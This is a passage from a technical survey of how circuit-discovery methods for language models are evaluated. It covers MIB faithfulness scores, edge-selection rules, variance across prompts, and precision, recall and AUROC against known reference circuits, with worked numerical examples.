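Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) trains a mask for every edge, as Edge Pruning does, but draws the masks differently. For each edge it learns a number θ, the estimated probability that the edge belongs in the circuit. With probability θ(1 − θ), it draws the mask uniformly from between 0 and 1. Otherwise the mask is exactly 0 or 1. If θ is 0.7, the mask is 1 in 59.5% of draws, 0 in 19.5%, and in between in 21%. An edge whose θ is close to 0 or 1 is therefore nearly always fully off or fully on. The training loss combines KL divergence with a size penalty.

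Mueller and colleagues then rank the edges by θ and take circuits of every size from that one ranking. This avoids a separate training run for each size, but training used only one size penalty, so most of the circuits are larger or smaller than those the penalty favours. UGS matches EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small but does much worse on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 (0.20 against 0.08). This may be because the multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, compared with 10,000 for IOI. On the larger models, UGS ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU.

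#### Why exact measurements don't always win

Exact edge patching, which measures the single-edge effects that EAP estimates, has the best score on IOI in GPT-2 small. But on the same task in Qwen-2.5, it does worse than EAP, scoring 0.49 compared with EAP's 0.15.

Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for exact patching's weaker results. It takes so long that they used fewer examples, which makes the measurements noisier, and it ignores interactions between edges. EAP ignores those interactions too, so the smaller number of examples more likely explains the difference between the two methods. Considering edges together doesn't guarantee the best results either, since UGS does so and isn't the best method overall.

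*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanism inside attention heads that makes single-edge tests misleading. In its example, a head attends to three positions with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it copies are 1, 1 and 0, so it outputs 1. If an ablation suppresses attention to the first position, its weight shifts to the second, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if attention to both positions is suppressed, as in an OR gate. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair, and they found cases of it in every input they examined.

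Gradients miss the effect as well. Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j, and let gⱼ be how fast the output changes with that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score behind the weight is

sⱼ · Σ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ), summed over the other positions k

In the example, the first position's gradient is 0.5 × [0.5 × (1 − 1) + 0 × (1 − 0)] = 0, so the position looks irrelevant. GIM, the method Edin and colleagues propose, recomputes the weights for the gradient calculation as if attention were spread more evenly. If the weights became 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient would be 0.4 × [0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1] = 0.08, and the position would no longer look irrelevant.

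When computing gradients, GIM also treats the scaling factor in the model's normalisation layers as fixed, because otherwise removing one component makes the others look larger. It halves the gradient where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, to avoid counting that input twice.

### Results since the benchmark's release

MIB was the basis of a competition at BlackboxNLP 2025, a workshop on interpreting language models. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One team built a hybrid ensemble that averages the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and an Edge Pruning run whose masks start from the EAP-IG scores. Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how it chose edges from them. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single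 edges.

Arad and colleagues report that every entry matched or beat the strongest baselines. However, their tables mix scores from two test sets. They describe the results as private-test scores, but the baseline rows repeat MIB's public-test figures. The next table uses the private-test baselines from Mueller and colleagues instead, for IOI only.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen-2.5 |
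|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.89 | 1.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.01 | 0.48 | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Better edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

No entry improves on the best baseline CMD here, but the hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR on both models. Among the other combinations it was tested on, the edge-selection method beats the best baseline CMD only on easy science questions in Gemma-2 (0.03 against 0.04), and it does much worse on multiple choice in Llama-3.1 (0.45 against 0.12). Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and the best method depends on the score. They didn't compare running times.

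GIM has since produced higher CPR scores. Edin and colleagues report an average of 2.13 on the public test sets, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG with blended inputs, but they describe GIM's CMD as only comparable to EAP-IG's. They suggest GIM is better at distinguishing edges that help from edges that hurt, which matters more for CPR because CMD ranks edges by absolute score. If so, most of the recent progress has been in finding circuits that do the task well rather than circuits that match the model.

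### Edges that work against the right answer

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), a group that includes four of MIB's authors, criticize the benchmark in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, the paper for their edge-selection entry. They argue that ranking edges by absolute score selects too many with negative effects, which can make circuits less faithful.

Suppose that five edges have effects of +12, −8, −7, +6 and +5 on the logit difference, and that the effects simply add up. (In MIB, a positive score marks an edge that helps.) The full model scores 8 with all five. A method has to choose three:

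| Rule | Edges chosen | Circuit's score | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest absolute scores (used for CMD) | +12, −8, −7 | −3 | −0.38 |
| Highest signed scores (used for CPR) | +12, +6, +5 | 23 | 2.88 |
| At least two positive edges, then highest absolute | +12, +6, −8 | 10 | 1.25 |

Nikankin and colleagues propose the last rule, which reserves a fixed share of places for the edges with the highest positive scores and fills the rest by absolute value. Mueller and colleagues had chosen absolute scores because CMD is supposed to cover any edge with a strong effect, in either direction. The example shows that a faithful circuit needs some negative edges, but that choosing the edges with the largest effects doesn't necessarily give the right proportion of positive to negative ones.

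The new rule improved CMD on three of six validation sets and worsened it on the other three. The largest relative gain was on IOI in GPT-2 small, where CMD fell from 0.041 to 0.022. The best share of positive edges varied by model and task, so it needs tuning for each combination.

Nikankin and colleagues made two other changes. They recomputed the EAP-IG scores on ten resamples of the training data and found that 9.1% of edges for IOI in GPT-2 small had scores that changed sign between resamples. Dropping edges with unreliable scores improved CPR in all six validation cases, but it worsened CMD on IOI in Qwen-2.5 from 0.025 to 0.285. They also replaced step-by-step selection with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. In early experiments, this reached much higher totals but hardly improved faithfulness. They infer that the edge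 scores are the weak point.

On the test sets, the combination they chose for CMD improved four of the six results by at most 0.003 and worsened the other two by up to 0.010. Small differences in procedure can change CMD far more. Their EAP-IG baseline for multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 has a CMD of 0.185, while Mueller and colleagues report 0.08 for EAP-IG on the same public test set. One reason may be that the baseline builds each circuit backwards from the output, whereas Mueller and colleagues generally took the highest-scoring edges directly.

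### Circuits that outperform the model

CPR has no upper limit, because f can exceed 1. EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2. The full model contributes a fixed 0.25 of that, so the weighted average of f over the nine smaller circuits must be about 3.9. On average, these circuits favour the right name almost four times as strongly as the model does, relative to the empty circuit. They may be good evidence about which edges help, but they don't reproduce Gemma-2's behaviour.

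UGS has a CPR on IOI of 0.97 in GPT-2 small and 0.98 in Qwen-2.5, about what a perfect match with the model would give, yet several methods rank above it with far higher scores. Node circuits can also rank first. On multiple choice in Llama-3.1, node attribution patching with integrated gradients has the highest CPR in MIB's public results, 1.87, although its CMD of 0.33 is worse than EAP-IG's 0.14. Edin and colleagues left node methods out, so GIM ranks first on that task in their comparison, with 1.65.

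Mueller and colleagues created CPR for finding the parts that improve performance and CMD for explaining the whole behaviour, so they would not regard this as an error. That is reasonable as long as nobody takes a high CPR as a sign of a good explanation. Before averaging, the leaderboard passes each score through a sigmoid, which maps it to between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of very high values. A method still gains from a CPR above 1, since a CPR of 1 becomes 0.73 and a CPR of 3.2 becomes 0.96.

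#### A clipped score

Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, propose a score that can't exceed 1. They look for circuits that explain a model's answer to a single prompt instead of a whole task. For one prompt, the difference between the model's score on the original and on the altered version can be tiny, and dividing by it makes f erratic. Their alternative is derived from CMD and, in the notation used here, equals

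1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

The result is 1 when the circuit matches the model (f = 1). It falls equally as f moves above or below 1, reaching 0 when f is 0 or less and when f is 2 or more. Wu and Barez illustrate it with three marketing questions for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They score both the model and the circuit by the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

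| Question | Model, original | Model, altered | Circuit | f | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0 |

Clipping prevents a few extreme prompts from dominating an average, but it doesn't solve the problem of small denominators. The circuit is within 0.14 of the model in question 1 and off by 1.09 in question 3, but both questions get a score of 0.

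Mueller and colleagues had left their scores unbounded because the best and worst possible values in a real network are hard to know in advance, and any bounds would therefore discard information. The clipped score does discard some, since f = 2 and f = 20 both become 0. That loss may be acceptable for a benchmark that averages over many prompts and tasks, but someone trying to work out why a circuit fails would want the original values.

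Clipping also doesn't change how circuit sizes are weighted, and the main finding in *Query Circuits* is about small circuits. Wu and Barez paraphrase a question nine times, compute EAP-IG scores for all ten versions, build a circuit from each set of scores, and keep the circuit that best matches the model on the original question. With 5,000 edges, 1.3% of the model, these circuits scored about 0.6 on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Ordinary EAP-IG needed about 200,000 edges, or 52%, to match that. Part of the gain comes from using the same score to choose the best of the ten circuits and to evaluate it. The improvement is still large, but it occurs at a size that has almost no weight in CPR or CMD.

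### What the multiple-choice tasks measure

Wu and Barez also object to MIB's altered prompts for multiple-choice questions. The altered prompts relabel the options, for instance from A, B, C and D to 1, 2, 3 and 4, or reorder them, but keep the same question. Counterfactual ablation finds only what differs between the two prompts, so the resulting circuits mostly match answers to labels and contain little of the reasoning or recall that produces the answer. Wu and Barez instead replace the question with a generic one, "Which is the most possible answer?", and keep the options.

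This matters little for the colour questions, which Mueller and colleagues chose to isolate the multiple-choice format from knowledge, but more for the science questions, which they present as a test of basic scientific knowledge. They accept that the altered prompt largely defines the task. They say they chose it because the science questions vary too much in wording for a common template, so they couldn't swap one noun or colour for another as they did in the colour questions. A low CMD on the science questions is therefore evidence that a method can find how the model selects a label, but not that it can find how the model determines which answer is correct.

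## When two curves cross: one GPT-2 task measured at five faithfulness targets

MIB combines ten circuit sizes into one score because the ranking of methods could depend on the size. Similarly, in a September 2026 preprint, *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 small that do the IOI task almost equally well, and which version had the smaller circuit depended on how faithful the circuit had to be. Elimadi worked alone as an independent researcher and extracted each circuit only once, so the figures are more useful as a worked example than as a finding about GPT-2.

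### A standard model and a robust one

Elimadi compared two versions of GPT-2 small to find out whether a model with simpler-looking internal representations also has smaller circuits. Both started from OpenAI's released model and were trained further on the same billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The standard version was trained only to predict the next token, while the other went through adversarial training. For every batch, a ten-step search made small changes to the input tokens' vectors in the direction that worsened the model's predictions. The model was then trained on the average of its normal loss and its loss on the altered vectors.

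Elimadi trained six such models with different settings. Four passed a check meant to catch models that resist only weak attacks, and Elimadi picked the most robust of the four. An attack raises its loss by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the standard model. On 1,000 IOI prompts, the robust model picks the right name 99.4% of the time and the standard model 99.6%.

The robust model looks simpler inside. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features, had 1,196 features active on the IOI prompts for the robust model and 1,612 for the standard one.

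To measure circuit size, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 edges of each model with EAP-IG on 200 IOI prompts, then measured the normalised faithfulness f of circuits of 16 sizes, from one edge to the whole model. The table gives the smallest of those sizes at which f reaches each target.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model | Smaller circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 | standard, by about half |
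| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 | tie |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 | tie |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 | robust, by a factor of 4 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 | robust, by a factor of 8 |

The underlying values of f explain the pattern:

| Edges | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Robust model | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

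The curves cross between 512 and 1,000 edges. After that, the standard model's curve is almost flat, with f rising by only 0.04 from 1,000 to 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness corresponds to a large difference in size. Both models need 1,000 edges to reach 87%, but to reach 91% the standard model needs 8,000 while the robust model still needs only 1,000. The fourfold difference at 90% exists only because the standard model is 0.01 below the target at 2,000 edges.

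The eightfold difference at 95% is also fragile. The robust model reaches 0.97 at 2,000 edges, drops to 0.92 at 4,000, and recovers to 0.98 at 8,000. If a circuit counts only when every larger circuit also meets the target, the robust model needs 8,000 edges and its advantage shrinks to a factor of two.

### What the area adds up

The standard model does better by area under the curve, scoring 0.87 to the robust model's 0.60. These areas can exceed 1 because Elimadi plots f against the natural logarithm of the number of edges, so a method with f = 1 at every size would score ln 32,491, or about 10.4. Both areas are far below that because the smallest circuits have negative f, down to −1.08, which means they do worse than the empty circuit. Elimadi suspects that the cause is ranking by absolute score, which Nikankin and colleagues also criticised in MIB.

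On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the circuit has about the same weight, so the step from one edge to two counts as much as the step from 8,000 to 16,000. Splitting the area by circuit size shows where the standard model gets its lead:

| Circuit size | Standard model | Robust model | Standard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 128 edges | −3.40 | −3.58 | 0.18 |
| 128 to 1,000 edges | 1.06 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
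| 1,000 edges to the whole model | 3.21 | 3.35 | −0.14 |
| Total | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.27 |

Much of the standard model's lead comes from circuits of at most 128 edges. The best of these recovers only 13% of the behaviour, too little for them to be useful as explanations. If the axis started at 256 edges instead of one, the robust model would be slightly ahead, 4.14 to 4.11. It would also be ahead on a linear axis like MIB's, where the same values of f give average heights of 0.96 for the robust model and 0.94 for the standard one.

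The area also depends on how edges are selected and ranked. When Elimadi picked edges so that the circuit stayed connected, the EAP-IG area on IOI rose by 0.81, three times the difference between the models. A newer ranking method, EAP-GP, gave negative areas for both models and reversed their order (−0.70 for the robust model, −0.97 for the standard one), although Elimadi can't rule out a bug in that implementation.

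Elimadi uses the area only to describe partial recovery and bases the main conclusion on targets of 85% and above, because less faithful subgraphs reproduce too little of the behaviour to count as circuits. This is reasonable, but it excludes the only target at which the standard model was ahead.

### How much of the result holds up

The other three robust models that passed the check also had an advantage at high targets, needing 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. But all of the robust models are compared with the same standard model, so if that model is unusual, every result is affected. Elimadi also trained a second pair on a different web corpus, FineWeb. At 95%, the robust model in that pair needed 2,000 edges and the standard model needed 8,000, half as many as the first standard model.

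The standard model's lead at 70% faithfulness did not reappear in the FineWeb pair, where the robust model needed 512 edges and the standard model needed 1,000. The standard model wasn't ahead at any of the five targets in that pair, so the evidence for the crossing is weaker than the evidence for the difference at high faithfulness.

The size grid is coarse. A reported size of 1,000 means that f passed the target somewhere between 512 and 1,000 edges, so tied sizes can differ by almost a factor of two. If f rises steadily between grid points, the eightfold difference at 95% could be anywhere between fourfold and sixteenfold.

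Elimadi didn't repeat the circuit search with other prompts or retrain the standard model with another seed, so the sampling error is unknown. IOI is also the only task where the models perform equally well. On Greater-Than, the robust model again needed fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness (2,000 against 8,000), but it put less excess probability on valid years (0.44 against 0.67).

Another possible explanation for the smaller circuits is that EAP-IG ranks the robust model's edges more accurately. EAP-IG estimates an edge's effect from slopes measured while the input vectors change gradually, and adversarial training makes the model less sensitive to changes in those vectors. Elimadi says that the sizes are the smallest a fixed algorithm found, not the smallest possible. Comparing the EAP-IG scores with exact ablation in both models would help separate the two explanations.

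### When one size is enough

Elimadi compared two models with one method, but the same reasoning applies to two methods on one model. Suppose that method A's circuit is at least as faithful as method B's at every size. Any fixed size then ranks A at least as high. So does any faithfulness target, because at whatever size B reaches the target, A has reached it too. An area gives the same order however it weights the sizes, as long as no weight is negative. (If the aim is to match the model and f can exceed 1, "more faithful" here has to mean closer to 1.)

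None of this holds if the curves cross. At 512 edges the standard GPT-2 is ahead by 0.12, and at 2,000 edges the robust one is ahead by 0.08. The gap between the areas under two curves is a weighted sum of such differences, so different weights can put either curve first. Using an area avoids picking one size, but the weights then determine how much each size counts, and readers are less likely to notice that choice than a stated size.

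Even if the curves never cross, comparing the methods at a single size shows only their order. The gap between them could be large at that size and almost zero at others.

### Two verdicts on EAP

This may be why two comparisons give such different impressions of EAP. On IOI with 30 templates, Bhaskar and colleagues found KL divergences of about 3.5 or more for EAP and at most 0.25 for Edge Pruning. On MIB's IOI task in GPT-2 small, EAP has a CMD of 0.03, the same as UGS, another method that trains masks. But almost everything about the two tests differs:

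| | Bhaskar and colleagues | MIB |
|---|---|---|
| Score | KL divergence over the whole vocabulary | Normalised logit difference between two names |
| Counterfactuals | The study's own altered prompts | A fixed altered prompt for each item |
| Circuit size | About 3.4% of the edges | Ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% |
| Mask method | Edge Pruning, trained for that size | UGS, one ranking for every size |

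The choice of score favours Edge Pruning in the first test and EAP in the second. Like Edge Pruning, UGS trains on KL divergence, but MIB scores it on the logit difference, which EAP can use directly. The choice of score probably isn't the whole explanation, since Edge Pruning also beat EAP on the logit difference.

Circuit size may matter more. The 3.4% circuits lie between MIB's 2% and 5% sizes, which together have only 6% of the weight in CMD. EAP could fail badly in that range and still keep its good score. UGS is also a different method from Edge Pruning, so a tie with UGS is weak evidence of how EAP would compare with Edge Pruning on MIB.

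The two results are therefore compatible even if the curves never cross. A mask method could be ahead at every size, with a lead that almost disappears in the large circuits that dominate CMD. Testing which difference matters most would require changing one at a time, for instance by running Edge Pruning on MIB's prompts at MIB's ten sizes.

### The spread around a curve

Whether two curves appear to cross can also depend on which prompts were sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a discovered circuit is a statistical estimate and needs a measure of uncertainty. An edge's effect varies from prompt to prompt, and a search averages it over a limited sample. Small errors in these averages can change which edges rank in the top k. Méloux et al. recommend redrawing the prompts at random many times and reporting how much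 the circuits change.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher separated three sources of variation: drawing new prompts of the same kind, rephrasing the prompts, and moving from one individual prompt to another.

#### New prompts and new wording

For the first source, Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. They attribute part of the variation to EAP-IG itself, which multiplies an edge's total change by the average slope, as though the edge's value changed at a constant rate. In the earlier example, the logit difference equals the edge's value e up to 2.5 and then stays at 2.5. Suppose e jumps from 0 to 2.5 in the first of five steps and then rises gradually to 5. The slope is 1 at the start of the first step and 0 at the start of the others, so the average slope is 0.2 and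 EAP-IG estimates an effect of 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in e during that step, which gives the correct effect, 1 × 2.5 = 2.5.

Circuits from CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as circuits from EAP-IG, and often more. They weren't consistently more faithful, so a more stable ranking doesn't necessarily improve the trade-off between size and faithfulness.

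How much circuits vary between samples also depends on whether they consist of whole components or edges. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran EAP-IG on three samples for each of six models and two tasks. Pairs of circuits shared on average 80% to 92% of their combined components, which were whole heads and MLP blocks. There are far fewer ways to choose among 156 components than among 32,491 edges. By contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues found an overlap of under 40% for ACDC's edge circuits in Pythia-1.4b.

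Rephrasing has a larger effect. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Wu and colleagues found two groups of sentence templates whose circuits had almost no edges in common. They also swapped the circuits of two sentences from different templates. The circuits had 712 and 754 edges and shared only 12.6% of their combined edges. On the second sentence, the full model gave the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. The sentence's own circuit gave the right form 0.07 more, but the other sentence's circuit gave the wrong form 0.22 more.

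Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task, since there is no limit to the ways of phrasing it. They found that weight-sparse transformers don't avoid the problem. On a task of closing quotation marks, circuits from different templates overlapped by an average of 31% in a sparse model and 37% in a dense model of similar ability.

A faithfulness curve for several templates may therefore average over several mechanisms. This could partly explain why EAP did badly on IOI with 30 templates but came close to Edge Pruning on IOI with one. Averaging edge scores over all the templates could give a middling rank to edges that are essential for only a few templates.

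#### Single prompts

The third kind of variation is the most extreme. Wu and colleagues measure a circuit's error as |1 − f|. For one sentence about a plural noun, the error was 0.27 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 in larger circuits.

Part of the reason is that the denominator can be tiny, a problem Wu and Barez also found on single prompts. If the model's scores on the original and altered prompts differ by 0.005 and the circuit misses the model's score by 0.4, the error is 0.4 / 0.005 = 80. If the difference is 0.5, the same miss gives an error of 0.8. Wu and colleagues found that the prompts with very high errors usually had a difference near zero, and that the circuit's absolute miss tended to be smaller on these prompts.

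Division explains the size of the swings but not why the error rises when edges are added. To explain the rise, Wu and colleagues point out that a single prompt tests the circuit on one input. A 31-edge circuit may compute something quite different from what the model computes and still give almost the same number on that input by chance. Adding edges can bring the circuit closer to the model on most inputs while moving it further away on that one. A close match averaged over many prompts is less likely to be a coincidence, so the averaged curve usually rises more steadily, though the robust GPT-2's curve still dips at 4,000 edges.

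On prompts where the model's score changes little, the most important edges contribute much less than usual, while the minor ones contribute about as much as usual. A circuit with a fixed number of edges therefore captures a smaller share of the total effect. Wu and colleagues call this selective contribution scaling, and the pattern generally held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m.

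They regard the variation between prompts as largely harmless and recommend summing the scores over all prompts before dividing, which gives prompts with tiny differences little influence. This is sensible for a curve that describes a task, but less reassuring for someone who wants to explain the model's answer to one prompt, because a circuit that misses that answer explains it poorly.

To reduce the noise, Wu and colleagues also define a pessimistic error, which is the worst error at a given size or any larger one. The stricter reading of the robust GPT-2's curve applies the same idea to an average over prompts. Under that reading, the model needs 8,000 edges to reach 95% faithfulness.

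### Choosing one circuit to study

Papers that use circuits often pick one point on the curve by fixing either a faithfulness target or a size. Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) fixed a faithfulness target in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, which studies why language models that accept speech tend to follow written text over speech when the two disagree. They measured faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model's heads and neurons, then used the smallest circuit above 0.8 for their later experiments. This was 20% for Qwen2-Audio and 10% for Ultravox.

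One of these experiments removed the text circuit. On questions about numbers, the share of answers that followed the audio then rose from 0.44 to 0.85 in Qwen2-Audio and from 0.18 to 0.95 in Ultravox. Effects that large would probably remain after a moderate change in circuit size. Comparisons between the text and audio circuits need more care, because Cho and colleagues found that audio circuits were generally less faithful than text circuits of the same size. The target of 0.8 is also below the 85% that Elimadi requires before calling something a circuit. In the standard GPT-2, raising the target from 0.8 to 0.9 quadruples the circuit's size.

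Seth and colleagues took the other approach in tests of their software library, CircuitKIT. They set a parameter called sparsity to 0.3 by default and compared six discovery methods on IOI in GPT-2 small at that setting. (An example run has 46 of the 156 components in its circuit, which suggests that 0.3 is the share kept, although sparsity elsewhere usually means the share left out.)

ACDC did worst, with a circuit faithfulness of 0.21 under counterfactual ablation, compared with 1.00 for EAP. Seth and colleagues attribute this to the setup rather than ACDC's search, because they had to convert ACDC's set of edges into a fixed number of components. Comparing circuits at one size therefore disadvantages methods that have no direct control over size.

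In the same test, the ranking of two methods also depended on the type of ablation, even at a fixed circuit size. With counterfactual ablation, EAP-GP scored 1.00 and CD-T, which traces relevant signals forward through the network, scored 0.89. With zero ablation, EAP-GP scored 0.22 and CD-T scored 1.00.

Still, an analyst has to choose one circuit to study. Explaining a mechanism means working out what each head does, what it passes on, and whether interventions have the predicted effects. The OpenAI researchers spent about a day on each circuit in their small weight-sparse models, and few people would repeat that work for circuits of ten different sizes. Setting a faithfulness target in advance is a fair way to choose the circuit, since it prevents the analyst from picking whichever one is easiest to explain. Fixing the size is also defensible if the analyst can examine only a limited number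 of parts.

The analyst can still check whether the conclusions depend on that choice. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main comparison at neighbouring thresholds, which takes far less work than interpreting a new circuit by hand. With nested circuits such as EAP-IG's, the analyst can also see which edges the next larger circuit adds.

A paper that ranks methods or models has less reason to report a single point, because nobody has to interpret each circuit by hand. Elimadi's table of f at all 16 sizes takes only a few lines, and it lets readers recompute the areas on a different axis and find that the order reverses.

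## Comparing discovered circuits with a reference circuit

A circuit can be small and faithful without being the one the model uses, so researchers also compare discovered circuits with a reference circuit. Some researchers choose a circuit in advance and build a model around it, while others use a circuit found by hand in an ordinary model, as in the first evaluations of ACDC.

### Precision, recall and AUROC

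Precision is the share of a discovered circuit's edges that belong to the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's edges that the discovered circuit contains. Both depend on how many edges the method keeps. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all circuit sizes in one number. The ACDC paper reported AUROC for each method. If a method ranks the edges, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the reference ranks above a randomly chosen one outside it.

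Suppose a model has 100 edges and four of them form its circuit. Method A ranks those four 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 36th, while method B ranks them 9th, 10th, 11th and 12th. There are 4 × 96 = 384 pairs of a true edge and a wrong one. Method A puts 32 of these pairs in the wrong order, because 32 wrong edges rank above the last true one. Method B also puts 32 pairs in the wrong order, because eight wrong edges rank above each of the four true ones. Both methods therefore have an AUROC of 1 − 32/384 ≈ 0.92.

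| Edges kept | Precision, A | Recall, A | Precision, B | Recall, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 25% | 75% | 33% | 100% |
| 36 | 11% | 100% | 11% | 100% |

If four edges are kept, A includes three of the circuit's four edges and B includes none. If twelve are kept, B includes the whole circuit and A still lacks one edge. The equal areas don't show this difference, just as the areas under two faithfulness curves don't show whether the curves cross. B's eight wrong edges barely lower its AUROC because they are only 8% of all the wrong edges, although they are twice as many as the edges in the circuit.

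### Models built around a known circuit

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP into transformers. RASP's operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do, so the program determines which components the model needs. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning on two Tracr models, and it recovered both circuits exactly. This is encouraging, but the test is easy because a compiled model contains little besides the program.

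InterpBench, a collection of 86 small models with known circuits, is meant to be more realistic. Most of them are transformers trained with a Tracr model as a template. Training replaces a component's value in both models with its value on another input, and adjusts the new model until its output changes in the same way as the Tracr model's. It also replaces the values of components outside the intended circuit and penalises any effect on the output. The new model should compute the same thing in the same places as the Tracr model, but with weights more like those of an ordinary model.

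Mueller and colleagues included a model of this kind in MIB and measured how well each method recovered its edges. The best version of EAP-IG had an AUROC of 0.81, random selection had 0.44, and exact edge patching had 0.28. Random rankings should average 0.5, so the 0.44 suggests that scores on a single model are noisy. Even so, 0.28 is poor for a method that measures each edge's effect directly and has the lowest CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. A method can therefore score well on faithfulness in one model and still recover edges poorly in another. Because the two scores come from different models, they don't show that exact patching finds faithful but wrong circuits.

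### How much of the circuit a method finds at the right size

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, compared circuit discovery methods on 16 models with known circuits and introduced their own method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL). Most methods start from scratch on each model, but GCL trains a graph neural network on 25 other models with known circuits, then uses it to predict which edges belong to a new model's circuit. The network passes information between connected edges, so its score for one edge can depend on neighboring edges.

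GCL does well on AUROC, with a median of 0.946 over the 16 models. This is close behind EAP-IG and PGExplainer (0.950), a second method that Tan and colleagues adapted from graph learning. EAP and ACDC score slightly lower.

The methods rank differently when each may keep no more edges than the true circuit has. GCL's median precision is then 0.534 and its median recall 0.462, so it typically finds a little under half of the circuit. That is far better than chance, since the median circuit has only 5.7% of the model's edges. But ACDC and EAP have higher precision and recall than GCL, despite their lower AUROC. Removing the exchange of information between edges lowers GCL's median AUROC only from 0.946 to 0.926, but at this size limit it lowers precision to 0.381 and recall to 0.300.

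Even the AUROC ranking depends on which circuit sizes are used. Tan and colleagues followed MIB in computing AUROC from ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. In their smallest test models, which have 110 edges, three of those sizes amount to less than one edge, and the sizes jump from about five edges to eleven, skipping a circuit with 5.7% of the edges, or about six. When they used every possible cut-off instead, ACDC had the highest median and PGExplainer fell below GCL. This comparison still isn't perfectly even, because ACDC's curve has at most 16 points, while the ranking methods have one for every distinct score.

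The study also provides direct evidence on whether faithful circuits are the right ones. Subnetwork Probing, which trains a mask to preserve the model's behaviour, scores better than GCL on CPR and CMD. On AUROC, however, its edge-masking version only matches GCL, and its node-masking version does worse. GCL learns from known circuits and Subnetwork Probing learns from behaviour, so each does best on the measure closest to its training. If faithfulness reliably identified the true edges, the rankings by faithfulness and by AUROC should agree more closely.

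### Choosing between two circuits of the same size

Most people who search for a circuit have no reference circuit, so they have to choose among candidates by faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the more faithful of two equally large circuits is also the better one.

They used fourteen tasks, ten of them from InterpBench. The other four have circuits that people found by hand: IOI, Greater-Than and acronym completion in GPT-2 small, and docstring completion in the four-layer model described earlier. The reference circuits for these four come from the published analyses and have 963 edges for IOI, 235 edges for Greater-Than, 24 edges for docstring completion and 8 heads for acronym completion.

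InterpBench's software keeps or ablates whole components, and a kept component sends its output along all its outgoing edges. Keeping only the edges drawn in the reference graph would cut off some of that output, so when Geng and colleagues converted the InterpBench circuits, they kept every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit. In one model this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587. They checked that the converted circuits gave the same answers as the originals.

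The behaviour score, Q, is the share of answers on which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, any valid year counts as correct. Everything outside the circuit takes values from other prompts, which the paper calls resampling. Q is computed on 100 test prompts, each run with three different sets of replacement values. Faithfulness is the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's on 100 separate validation prompts, using resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.

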